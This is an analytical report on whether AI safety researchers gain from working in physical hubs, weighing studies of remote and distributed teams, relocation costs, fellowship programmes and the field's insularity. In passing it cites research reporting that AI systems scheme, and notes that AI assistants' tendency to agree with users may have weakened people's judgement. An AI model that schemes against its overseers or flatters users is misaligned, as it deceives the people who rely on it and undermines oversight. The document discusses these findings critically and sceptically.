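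The study treated everyone in the same city as local, so two co-authors at opposite ends of London would count as a local team whether or not they ever met. It is therefore more informative about moving to Berkeley or London than about joining a hub there.

Its evidence on who does what is more useful. Some journals ask authors to state their contributions, and Lin and colleagues collected almost 90,000 of these statements. They then followed 21,373 scientists who had published with both local and distributed teams.

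| Task | Share who did it in local teams | Share who did it in distributed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

The same person was less likely to help plan a project when some of the team worked elsewhere. This seems to have affected newcomers most. In distributed teams, two co-authors had a 33 per cent chance of having conceived the research together if they had the same number of citations, and a 23 per cent chance if one had 10,000 times as many as the other. In local teams, the chance stayed at about 34 per cent however unequal their citations were. Lin and colleagues point out that local teams may include more students working with their supervisors, which could explain part of the difference.

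### A penalty that may have disappeared

Another study Frey worked on, *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), had a more hopeful result for recent years. It covered almost 13 million teams in eleven fields from 1961 to 2020. It defined a team as an unchanging set of authors, and counted a team as distributed if at least one author had a different institution from the rest. A team's work counted as disruptive if its average score for the year was in the top tenth.

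About 13 per cent of the teams published in more than one year, so Chen and colleagues could see what happened when a team's members moved apart, for example because someone's partner got a job in another city. On average, moving apart made disruptive work 0.6 percentage points less likely, compared with a usual rate of about 10 per cent. By the fourth year after the move, the drop was over 2 points.

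The effect of splitting up changed over time. It was harmful in every period before 2010, made no clear difference in the 2010s as a whole, and seemed to help after 2015. Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Slack, Zoom and shared online documents for the change. In support, they found that splits did less harm in countries with more broadband connections, though this was only borderline significant.

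Better tools could explain why the harm disappeared, but not why splitting up became an advantage. VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a summary of the research, offers an answer. After 2010, but not before, the whole team benefited when a member moved to a higher-ranked university. The member who left may have picked up ideas from new colleagues and shared them with the old team. If so, a researcher who moves to a hub could also help the co-authors who stay.

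These teams had worked together before they split. The result therefore fits the evidence from Paris that labs may keep their partners after moving apart, and it does not show that strangers can start a project equally well online.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found a penalty for distributed teams in all periods. The two studies defined local and distributed teams differently and set different thresholds for disruptive work. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, two people who sit side by side at a hub are a distributed team if they have different employers. Neither study recorded where people sat, so some of the successful distributed teams after 2015 may have met in person frequently.

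### Problems with the disruption score

Both results also depend on a score that may not measure what it should. If the paper in the earlier example had listed more references, some later papers that cite it would also cite one of the added references, and many more papers would cite the references but not the paper itself.

| Later papers | Original list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the work | 10 | 6 |
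| Cite the work and a reference | 5 | 9 |
| Cite only a reference | 35 | 85 |
| Score | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The paper's score has changed from disruptive to derivative, although its contents and its 15 citations are the same. Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that growing reference lists have been lowering scores this way for decades.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). In 47 million papers, the average disruption score fell below zero at about 11 references and was lowest at about 30. Earlier work with the score had found that small teams were more disruptive than large ones. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of all sizes had reference lists of similar length, large teams scored as more disruptive.

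Huang and Xie's criticism also applies to research on distance, though they did not study it. Lin and colleagues did not adjust for the number of references, so if distributed teams cite more, that alone could produce some or all of the remaining gap of 0.9 points. But they got similar results with measures based on new scientific terms and new patent categories, which partly answers the criticism because those measures do not depend on reference lists.

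Huang and Xie also tested how often a celebrated paper outscored an ordinary one. On the standard score, papers that won a Nobel Prize did so 73 per cent of the time. The papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year did so only 26 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. On Huang and Xie's own version, which compares a paper with one reference at a time, celebrated papers scored higher 94 to 98 per cent of the time. But celebrated papers are highly cited, and the new score tends to be higher for such papers, so it may partly measure fame.

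Missing data are another problem. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues point out that a paper with no recorded references gets the top score of 1 as soon as someone cites it. Most of the original documents do contain references, but the database has lost them. Such records were more common in earlier decades, so they could create a false decline in scores over time.

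The score's defenders have replied. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the score's inventors, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptive work. Some of these studies use the wording of patents or the similarity of products instead of citations. A reply to Holst and colleagues also found a clear decline in the critics' own data. These are reasonable defences of the claim that research has become less disruptive, but they do little to support the claim about distance, since research could have become less disruptive for reasons unrelated to distance.

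Citation counts avoid the problem with reference lists, but the latest study to use them is hard to interpret. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, analysed 1.6 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online themselves. The average distance between co-authors had been rising for years and rose much faster after 2021. Citations in a preprint's first year increased until 2020 and then began to fall, even excluding work on COVID-19. The researchers suspect that losing unplanned in-person meetings made research worse.

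The two trends occurred in the same few years, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other, because the pandemic also closed laboratories, schools and borders. Lingfei Wu, who worked on the disruption study with Lin and Frey, told Physics World that he was surprised (*Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests*, 2025). In his own data, papers by distant teams had received more citations than papers by local teams.

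### Contacts lost during the pandemic

The office closures of 2020 provide better evidence about whom people talk to. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2021), Yang, Holtz and colleagues analyzed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States from the first half of 2020. They used employees who had already worked from home before the pandemic as a comparison group.

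Their own summary, Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Information Work*, gives these effects of working from home:

- The number of other business groups a person dealt with fell by 7 per cent.
- The share of collaboration time that people spent with those groups fell by 26 per cent.
- The share they spent with weak ties fell by 32 per cent.

Someone who had spent 10 per cent of their collaboration time with weak ties would now spend about 7 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's work suffered. They also had no data on unscheduled corridor conversations, which had presumably almost stopped, so the real loss of contact was probably larger.

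MIT's researchers are more like the members of a hub than Microsoft's staff are. In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) followed the emails of 2,834 MIT professors and postdoctoral researchers for 18 months from December 2019. They counted a link between two people as a weak tie if the two had no contacts in common.

When the campus closed in March 2020, the number of weak ties in a day's emails dropped by 56, or about 6 per cent. The number of new ones dropped by 39 per cent. Carmody and colleagues put the total loss by July 2021 at over 5,100 weak ties. But a typical day's emails contained only about 900, and

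5,110 ÷ 72 weeks ≈ 71,

which is close to the daily drop. The total therefore seems to count the same missing ties again each week, and 5,100 is probably far more than the number of pairs who lost touch.

Carmody and colleagues found that new email ties became rarer between people from different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other. They found no clear change between people with offices further apart, who had seldom met by chance anyway. Within a lab, new email ties increased, probably because people emailed questions they would once have asked aloud.

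This supports the claim that hubs help knowledge move between groups, because different labs within 150 metres of each other are a fair proxy for different organisations in one building. It also agrees with the Allen curve, although that curve falls much faster with distance. The loss appeared in email, so people had not simply moved their conversations online.

MIT reopened in September 2021, and many labs limited researchers to three days a week on site. The number of weak ties rose again, by about 68 a day more than the usual increase at the start of an academic year. New ties between neighbouring labs recovered only partly, possibly because of other restrictions, including limits on how many people could eat together.

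### Feedback for newcomers and its price

Whether proximity helps people learn is easiest to see in a job where colleagues leave written comments. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Engineers there must have colleagues review their code before it goes live.

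Before the pandemic, engineers whose teams sat together in one building received 24 per cent more comments on each piece of code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Most of this advantage disappeared after the offices closed. The number of comments they received fell by 18 per cent relative to the split teams, or about one and a half comments per program, and the lost comments were disproportionately the helpful ones.

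Returning to the office improved the code of engineers whose teammates were in the same building. The company asked for three days a week from 2023, and engineers came in for 1.9 on average. Relative to distributed teams, the chance that a program introduced a bug fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the chance that it added a file someone deleted within six months fell by 2.2 points, from a usual 15 per cent. The gains were about twice as large for younger and newer engineers. People who had spent longer on a team that sat together also kept writing better code after everyone began working from home, which suggests they had learnt something lasting.

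This took up experienced engineers' time. Before the pandemic, they wrote less code than their counterparts on distributed teams. They caught up when the offices closed and fell behind again when the offices reopened. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three periods.

Being a ten-minute walk away reduced feedback as much as being several states away. When a team that sat together hired one person elsewhere, the members who still sat together also gave each other much less feedback. Many teams met by video whenever one member could not attend in person, so they lost the chat before and after meetings.

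All the lost feedback was from teammates. Engineers received as many comments as before from colleagues on other teams. The study is therefore good evidence for putting a fellow in the same building as their mentor, but much weaker evidence for surrounding them with people from other organisations. A fellow whose mentor works in another country may get less help at a hub than they would expect from the number of people working there.

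While the retailer's offices were closed, engineers from teams that had sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs. A company loses its investment in training when engineers leave, so it has reason to invest too little. A hub's funders need not mind if researchers move to other jobs within the field, and LISA's founders didn't mind.

### Hybrid work, output and retention

Unlike these studies, *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) randomised where people worked for months at a time. In the experiment, 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company either worked partly from home or came to the office for six months in 2021 and 2022. The hybrid workers were more satisfied with their jobs, a third fewer of them quit, and their performance did not suffer.

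This is strong evidence that people can miss some days in the office without harm. It is not evidence about fully remote work, because the hybrid workers still saw their colleagues every week. The effect on retention may matter even more to small organisations than to a big company. If three of 30 staff would otherwise have left in a year, cutting departures by a third would keep one researcher who might take months to replace.

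*Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) compares the ideas that each employee at a company submitted through an internal website while working in the office, then at home, then under a hybrid arrangement. Employees submitted about as many ideas from home as from the office, but the quality fell. They submitted fewer ideas under hybrid work.

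The company's staff went through these phases in the same order, so Gibbs and colleagues had to separate the effect of hybrid work from other changes late in the period. They adjusted for the season and a steady trend, but employees might also have run out of obvious suggestions.

The two results are compatible if hybrid work leaves individual output alone but weakens collaboration. One possible reason is that people choose different days. Suppose that everyone on a team comes in for three days out of five, and each picks the days at random. Two of them can expect to overlap on

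5 × (3/5)² = 1.8 days a week.

All five members of a small team would be there together on only

5 × (3/5)⁵ ≈ 0.4 days a week,

or about once every two and a half weeks. If they agree on the days, they get three a week for the same amount of commuting. People partly solve this without help, and most of the retailer's engineers came in between Tuesday and Thursday. But a team that agrees on its own days can still miss everyone else, as Communications of the ACM notes. Naming one day when everybody comes would cost a hub almost nothing.

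### Which results carry over to small research teams

The best-known evidence in favour of working from home comes from routine jobs. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier trial at the Chinese travel agency Ctrip, in which customer service staff who worked from home performed 13 per cent better because they took fewer breaks and sick days and had a more convenient place to work. These staff handle one call after another and need little from their colleagues. The result is a poor guide to what researchers would gain from working at home, because they spend much of their time deciding what to do next.

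The other studies vary in how closely their subjects resemble a small AI safety team:

| Study | People | Relevance to a small research team |
|---|---|---|
| Brucks and Levav | Telecommunications staff in pairs | High for a single session on new ideas |
| Lin and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Scientists and inventors | High for the division of tasks, doubtful for breakthroughs |
| Carmody and colleagues | University researchers | High for contact between neighbouring groups |
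| Yang and colleagues | Microsoft employees | Moderate, since a small team has no internal divisions to lose touch with |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Young software engineers | High for junior staff who write code beside their teammates |
| Bloom and colleagues | Technology company employees | Moderate for retention, low for research quality |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Employees making suggestions | Low, since a suggestion takes far less work than a research project |

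Much AI safety research involves writing code, so the work of the retailer's engineers resembles it more than one might expect. The data on them end in mid-2024, however, and an engineer who now gets much of this feedback from an AI tool may lose less by sitting alone.

The size of the organisation also matters. Microsoft employees who switched to remote work still had tens of thousands of colleagues in the company directory. A researcher at a four-person organisation has three, and may know nobody else who works on the same problem. AI safety researchers who work far from any hub never form weak ties at all, which is a bigger setback than spending a third less time with them.

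How much a team loses by working apart depends on its members. Four experienced researchers who already have a plan could spend most of the month at home, meet to choose the next project, and perhaps get more done. If they take on two fellows for the summer, at least one of the four should work in the building with them on most days and expect to write less code until the fellows leave.

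## AI safety researchers who work away from the main hubs

Most AI safety researchers work outside the hubs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, though a commenter pointed out that some of the organisations it counts also work on broader questions. Constellation has perhaps 200 people on a typical day, LISA budgeted for 120 and FAR.Labs has about 40, for a total of about 360, or a third of the field. Many of the rest work alongside colleagues at an AI company or a university, but others work at home or in a city with hardly any other AI safety researchers.

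### Why they live elsewhere

AI safety researchers who work away from the main hubs are usually far from employers. In an older count, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* found 112 AI safety roles on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of these, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were in other cities or remote.

Many people cannot move to a hub because of visa restrictions. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* treats applicants with visa, location, funding or timing problems as a separate group, because their difficulty is unrelated to talent. The United States may also have become less attractive. In an American Institute of Physics survey, 74 per cent of US respondents thought that the country's policies since January 2025 had hurt the recruitment of foreign scientists and engineers. The survey concerned the physical sciences,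 so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

Other people could move but prefer not to. Fox and colleagues mention family ties and culture as reasons. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven* warns people who enjoyed an event at Lighthaven against assuming that the Bay Area is the right place to live. Its author helps run such events and prefers dinner parties around Boston.

Some jobs are tied to other cities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, notes that people who work on American policy generally need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European policy in Brussels. Professors have students and laboratories to look after at their universities. American universities and companies lead AI safety publishing, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and most American universities are far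 from Berkeley.

A university post can also give researchers some distance from the community. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compares academics' wariness to the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Working away from the main hubs can also be lonely. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel …* reports a 2024 survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Two-thirds often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, and another 6 per cent always did. Nobody asked people in Berkeley the same question, so the survey cannot show how much of the loneliness comes from distance and how much from a competitive field with few jobs.

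### Four ways to arrange it

A researcher who lives away from the main hubs has roughly four choices. The ratings below are judgements, and any of them could change depending on the researcher's mentor or landlord.

| Arrangement | Cost to the researcher | Access to mentors | Hiring prospects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Berkeley or London | High | Best, if the mentor works there too | Best for most non-profits and AI companies | Lowest |
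| Visit for three to six months | Low if a programme pays | Good, and may last after the visit | Good, if employers are hiring at the time | Moderate |
| Join a smaller local hub | Low | Often still online | Depends on local employers | Fairly high |
| Work fully online | Lowest | Good with an assigned mentor, poor otherwise | Limited by the number of remote jobs | Highest, with some exceptions |

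Moving to a hub doesn't guarantee a mentor or a job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Experienced researchers who could supervise them are scarce. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this scarcity makes organisations look for people who need little supervision. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 11 of 69 roles stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. A newcomer who moves to Berkeley without a place on a programme may therefore pay high rent and still find that nobody nearby has time to help.

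A visit can be enough to start a working relationship, and evidence from the labs in Paris suggests that people often keep working together after they move apart. Visas limit how long visitors can stay. MATS reports that its scholars could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limited non-citizens' visits to three.

Respondents to the Australian survey rated 15 barriers from 0 (no problem) to 5 (extreme). The worst were a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11) and a lack of mentorship (3.03). A co-working space mainly helps with a lack of local networks, which came eighth (2.33), and a lack of collaborators, which came twelfth (2.06). The survey's organiser still began looking into spaces in Sydney and Melbourne, partly because people might consider independent work if they had others around them.

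The answers also depended on the kind of work. Technical people complained most about mentorship (3.3), while people in governance complained most about jobs (3.46) and hardly at all about a lack of feedback (1.23). A local hub with one experienced engineer might help the technical group more than a hub with 20 other beginners.

Online programmes can connect researchers with mentors elsewhere. SPAR pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months of part-time, remote work, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Participants don't need a visa, and the part-time format may let them keep a job or stay on a degree course. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, say that earlier projects led to papers at leading conferences and to full-time job offers, but they don't give numbers for either.

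Fully remote jobs are uncommon. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research non-profit in London, has accepted remote fellows, and FAR AI has been open to remote staff. But only 13 per cent of 28,414 openings at AI start-ups in August 2026 were remote, according to FastAIJobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote* (2026). At companies that work on language models, the share was 6 per cent. Most of these openings are not safety jobs, and FastAIJobs counted hybrid jobs as office jobs.

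Working online does not always make someone's opinions independent. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood. A remote fellow who talks to one of them every week may pick up the same opinions as a fellow in Berkeley, but hears fewer people argue against those opinions.

### A move or two visits a year

Suppose that a researcher in a cheaper European city works on a grant and wants to spend time at LISA. She could move to London for a year or keep her flat and visit twice, for a month each time. LISA's list price for a hot desk is £450 a month. The other prices here are round assumptions, which anyone making the decision should replace with real quotes:

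- Her flat at home costs £700 a month, and a similar one in London costs £1,500.
- A furnished room or flat for a short stay costs £1,800 a month, on top of the rent at home.
- A return trip costs £400.
- The visa, related charges and removal costs for a move come to £2,000.

| | Move for a year | Two one-month visits |
|---|---|---|
| Desk at LISA | £5,400 | £900 |
| Extra housing | £9,600 | £3,600 |
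| Travel, visa and removal | £2,000 | £800 |
| Total | £17,000 | £5,300 |
| Cost per month in London | £1,417 | £2,650 |

The visits save £11,700 a year, but each month in London costs nearly twice as much. If she makes two visits that last m months in total, they cost

£800 + m × (£450 + £1,800),

which reaches £17,000 when m is 7.2. Moving is therefore cheaper if she wants to be in London for more than about seven months of the year. That is longer than the six months MATS's scholars could stay, so she would probably have to move by then anyway.

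The result is sensitive to housing costs. If the gap between the two rents were £400 a month instead of £800, moving would become cheaper at about five months. If she could sublet her flat whenever she was away, the visits would stay cheaper until she spent more than ten months in London.

A commenter on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of …* argued that organisations which believe in working together in person should pay more to people who come to the office. An employer who paid her £11,700 more after tax to live in London would cancel out the saving from living elsewhere.

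Programmes can greatly reduce the cost of visiting a hub. On Constellation's visiting fellowship, a researcher would still have to find her own income and the rent on the flat she left empty, but little else, and the fellowship's time limit would allow a three-month visit every year. MATS paid fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 and also covered housing, meals and travel. For anyone who can get in, this is by far the cheapest way to spend a season at a hub, but MATS made only about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for that round (MATS, 2026).

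For an established researcher who already has collaborators, the two visits seem a better use of money than moving. A beginner whose mentor works in London has a stronger case for moving, because the software engineers at the online retailer learnt most from teammates in the same building.

### Remote and in-person fellows

MATS strongly encourages people to attend in person. MATS's *Summer 2025* says this is because daily contact with other fellows and the wider field is a core part of the experience. MATS allows some people to take part remotely, depending mainly on their mentor's preference.

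The four-month extension that MATS ran from April to July 2024 is the best-documented case of a programme with both office and remote scholars. Scholars used it to finish research they had begun in the main programme. Of the 36 scholars, about 16 worked at LISA, 4 at FAR.Labs and 16 remotely. The remote scholars mostly cited visas and personal reasons, though some who lived in the United States preferred not to be in Berkeley. Around 75 per cent of all the scholars published their results in some form. Five months after the extension, 3 of the 18 who answered a survey had no job.

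MATS did not break these results down by location, and the groups were too small for a breakdown to show much. Suppose 24 of the 32 people who worked in London or remotely published something. A split of 14 in London and 10 remote would be quite likely by chance. We would need a split of 15 and 9 to be reasonably confident that location, or something associated with it, made a difference.

The remote and London scholars probably differed in more than where they worked. Scholars who could not get a visa may have had fewer jobs open to them afterwards, wherever they had worked. Those in London could more easily meet mentors in nearby time zones. The remote scholars had also been through the main programme, which MATS runs mostly in person, so they already knew their mentors. And the London group was only partly in person. The percentages MATS gives for office use fit 12 answers, with 7 from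 regular users, 3 from occasional users and 2 from people who hardly went.

Alumni surveys are also skewed because people with good news are more likely to answer. In a 2025 MATS survey, all four respondents whose latest round was this extension reported working at an AI safety organisation, though some people may have found jobs since the earlier follow-up.

Comparing SPAR with MATS would be a poor way to measure the effect of working remotely, because the programmes differ in other ways too. SPAR is part-time and accepts people who are still finding out whether they like research, while MATS fellows work full-time, receive a stipend and were each chosen over about 17 other applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that short or remote programmes keep fewer of their fellows in the field than the 80 per cent MATS reports, but this is a guess. Even if it is right, the difference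 could be due to how committed the fellows were when they started.

Visa decisions might allow a fairer test. MATS could compare fellows who got a visa to come to Berkeley with fellows who were refused one. Officials do not judge applicants on their ideas about AI safety, so the two groups should be similar in talent, although they would differ in nationality and perhaps in later job options. A round has about 120 fellows, so collecting enough refusals would take several rounds.

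The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS's written summary says that people named skills less often than connections, which doesn't match its own figures. A good remote mentor can teach skills and write a reference, so much of what alumni valued does not obviously depend on a shared office, though connections probably depend on one more than skills and references do.

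### Whether an AI assistant can replace a neighbour

AI assistants can now easily give lone researchers some of the help that LISA's founders thought they were missing, such as with installing software. A colleague who looks for flaws in an idea is harder to replace, because criticism is useful only if it is right and the researcher listens.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which took place at Procter & Gamble in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as a new product or package, and experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

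| | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | — | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did at least as well on average as a pair without it. AI also helped people think beyond their own specialism. Without it, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals looked alike. This is encouraging for a lone engineer who needs a lawyer's view, or a lone lawyer who needs an engineer's.

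Pairs of people using AI produced the most outstanding proposals, although their lead over individuals using AI was only borderline significant. If research depends on a few excellent ideas, a human colleague may still be worth having even when they improve the average idea very little.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60 per cent of the benefit to individuals came from AI doing things a teammate would otherwise do. AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations and pairs' work by only 0.15, and

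1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.6.

They call this indicative, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.3 on the difference between 0.37 and 0.15, so AI may have helped individuals and pairs equally.

The experiment also bears on the colleague who looks for flaws. Everyone wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time and people with AI about 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. The ideas that AI users chose were still better, because all their ideas were better to begin with. They may not have asked the AI to help them choose, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues think that AI's tendency to agree with people may have weakened their judgement. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite newer work which suggests that explanations written by AI can suppress independent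 judgement when people evaluate ideas.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to working in a hub. All the pairs worked by video call, and most were strangers, so it did not test the effect of sitting near someone you have known for a year. It measured one day's proposals, not whether people learnt anything lasting or finished a long project. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which probably give better criticism and can do much more of the work themselves.

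Better AI models may not replace everything a hub provides. A colleague who overhears a plan at lunch may mention a failed, unpublished experiment that the researcher would not have thought to ask an assistant about. An assistant also cannot introduce a newcomer to an employer who trusts its opinion of them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that proposals written with AI were more alike than those written without it. A researcher who stays away from Berkeley to think independently could lose some of that independence by discussing every idea with the same model as everyone else.

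AI may also reduce the demand for beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that recent progress has shifted hiring towards senior people, and predicts that the need for junior researchers will keep falling. So although newcomers can most easily replace help from someone at the next desk with AI, they may have more reason than before to meet employers in person.

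## Insularity and pressure to conform: what members and critics report

Researchers who work away from the hubs miss useful contacts. But critics think they may be better off in one respect, because hubs make their members think alike. The charge has four parts:

- Deference: people hold back in conversation because someone senior thinks otherwise.
- Shared assumptions: nobody questions certain beliefs because everyone nearby already holds them.
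- Exclusion: people with a different background or outlook do not get in, or do not feel welcome.
- Funders' presence: people work beside those who decide on their grants.

A hub could have one of these problems without the others. For example, its members might argue freely over lunch but never hear from anyone who doubts their basic premises.

### Deference in conversation

The most direct complaint about a hub comes from an anonymous critique of Redwood Research, published in March 2023, when Redwood still ran Constellation. Two of the critics were technical AI safety researchers, and all the critics thought that signing it would be professionally unwise. They had talked to current and former Redwood staff and people who had spent time at Constellation. Ten or more people, five of them Constellation members, described pressure to conform or defer, for example at lunch. The critics thought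 the problem was worse at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's own offices.

It is hard to tell how common this was at Constellation because the critics did not say how many people they had asked. Five out of six would be alarming, while five out of 50 might be normal for any office.

The complaint was originally even vaguer. A reader objected that every organisation puts some pressure on its members, even if only over small things like wiping down exercise machines after use. The critics accepted that their wording was hard to judge and explained that people felt they had to fit in with what they thought funders and senior leaders wanted.

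Nate Thomas, who then led Redwood, replied that he shared many of the critics' concerns but disagreed with parts of what they wrote. A member of the team running Constellation said a welcoming culture was important to its mission and invited complaints by email. Neel Nanda, who said he liked Constellation a lot, said an anonymous form might produce more criticism. Constellation had such a form, but only for members. A woman at ARC Evals, which had used the office, said she had never felt she needed to defer. She added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes did not notice things that bothered other people.

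*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of anonymised stories from Berkeley, gives a better idea of what people kept to themselves. Its author visited in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30. Most of them had some involvement in AI safety. The author asked when they had found it difficult to voice an opinion, which invited complaints, and chose some of the stories because they were surprising. The collection therefore cannot show how common such experiences were. But the people in it could correct their stories, and months later they said whether they still stood by them:

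| Subject of the stories | More strongly | As before | Less strongly | No longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back in social life | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Holding back in professional life | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other subjects | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

People had partly or wholly changed their minds about five of the six stories on professional life. Perhaps they became less afraid as they got to know others. If so, deference is mainly a problem for newcomers, including the fellows whom hubs most want to help.

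One young researcher avoided asking stupid questions because he had come to Berkeley to find mentors and feared they would dismiss him. That defeats much of the purpose of putting a beginner near experts. Another did not tell friends at Anthropic that he was sceptical of its deal with Google, partly because he might apply for a job there. A third kept half-formed ideas to himself because people tended to tear them down too early.

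These stories are about Berkeley's AI safety and effective altruism circles rather than one office, but social and office life there overlap. A commenter who had worked in Berkeley on short visits said that over a quarter of the people at nearly every social event came from the commenter's own office. Someone who falls out with colleagues may therefore also lose a good part of their social life.

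### Assumptions that nobody questions

In interviews published in 2024, 17 AI safety experts were asked whether the field had made any big mistakes. Eight called it too insular, and four thought people in it did too little thinking of their own. The interviewer did not ask everyone about these two criticisms, so we don't know whether the other experts agreed. Asking about mistakes also makes criticism more likely.

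The experts used "insular" to mean several things. Some wanted more contact with universities, or with people who study present harms of AI such as discrimination. Others thought that computer scientists undervalued the social sciences, or that the field's jargon put people off. These complaints concern the whole field and could all apply to a researcher working at home. One expert, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. If he is right, asking hub members whether they feel pressure will miss part of the problem.

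Transformer made the connection with buildings. It argued that when funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings, people may mistake groupthink for truth. (Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it was criticising its own donor's surroundings.)

One of its examples is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers to the subject kept reinventing existing methods.

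But the example also counts against the charge. Google DeepMind was cutting back some of this work in the week the article appeared. People inside the hub also heard doubts about a fashionable method from someone who worked on it, in Nanda's 2024 comments on Constellation's Slack. Many newcomers may still have lost time to the fashion.

Transformer also quotes a paper on scheming that warns AI researchers could repeat the mistakes of those who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. The paper points out that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the studies reporting that AI systems scheme. Members of this group already expected very powerful AI soon, so they may read too much into odd behaviour. More careful experiments would help, whether or not the researchers share an office.

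Outside reviewers could catch such errors, but many AI safety researchers avoid journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," which is easier to believe for researchers who share an office with many of those people.

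Redwood's critics described a project on which insularity may have wasted money. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone gets hurt, and had fallen well short. The critics said that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had failed at similar problems for almost a decade, and that Redwood should have read more of their work or consulted them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects.

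A single failure cannot settle this argument, but a hub could gather better evidence by asking outside experts and its own members to predict the results of, say, 20 projects before the projects begin. If the outsiders predicted better, they would know something the members were missing.

### People who do not get in

Any hub that chooses people by subject will have few members who think the subject is nonsense. Choosing them through personal contacts narrows the group further. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier than checking a stranger. Hubs are supposed to make finding people easier in this way, but this puts people nobody there has met at a disadvantage.

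One person in *The Seeker's Game* heard about an after-hours office party only because he happened to chat with an established professional. Several prominent researchers were there, and what they told him seemed useful for his research. An equally able person who had talked to someone else that day would not have known about the party.

Several people told Redwood's critics that they felt uncomfortable visiting Constellation, partly because of its lack of gender and racial diversity. The critics acknowledged that technical AI safety is mostly male everywhere, so a hub with perfectly fair admissions would still be mostly men. Visitors' discomfort is a separate problem that an operator can do more about.

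Two readers who commented on Transformer's article made similar complaints about the field's organisations in general. One said that people who do not expect disaster end up feeling crazy or ostracised. The other thought that the culture wasted the skills of people hired from outside. Neither named the organisations, so it is unclear whether any of them were in a hub.

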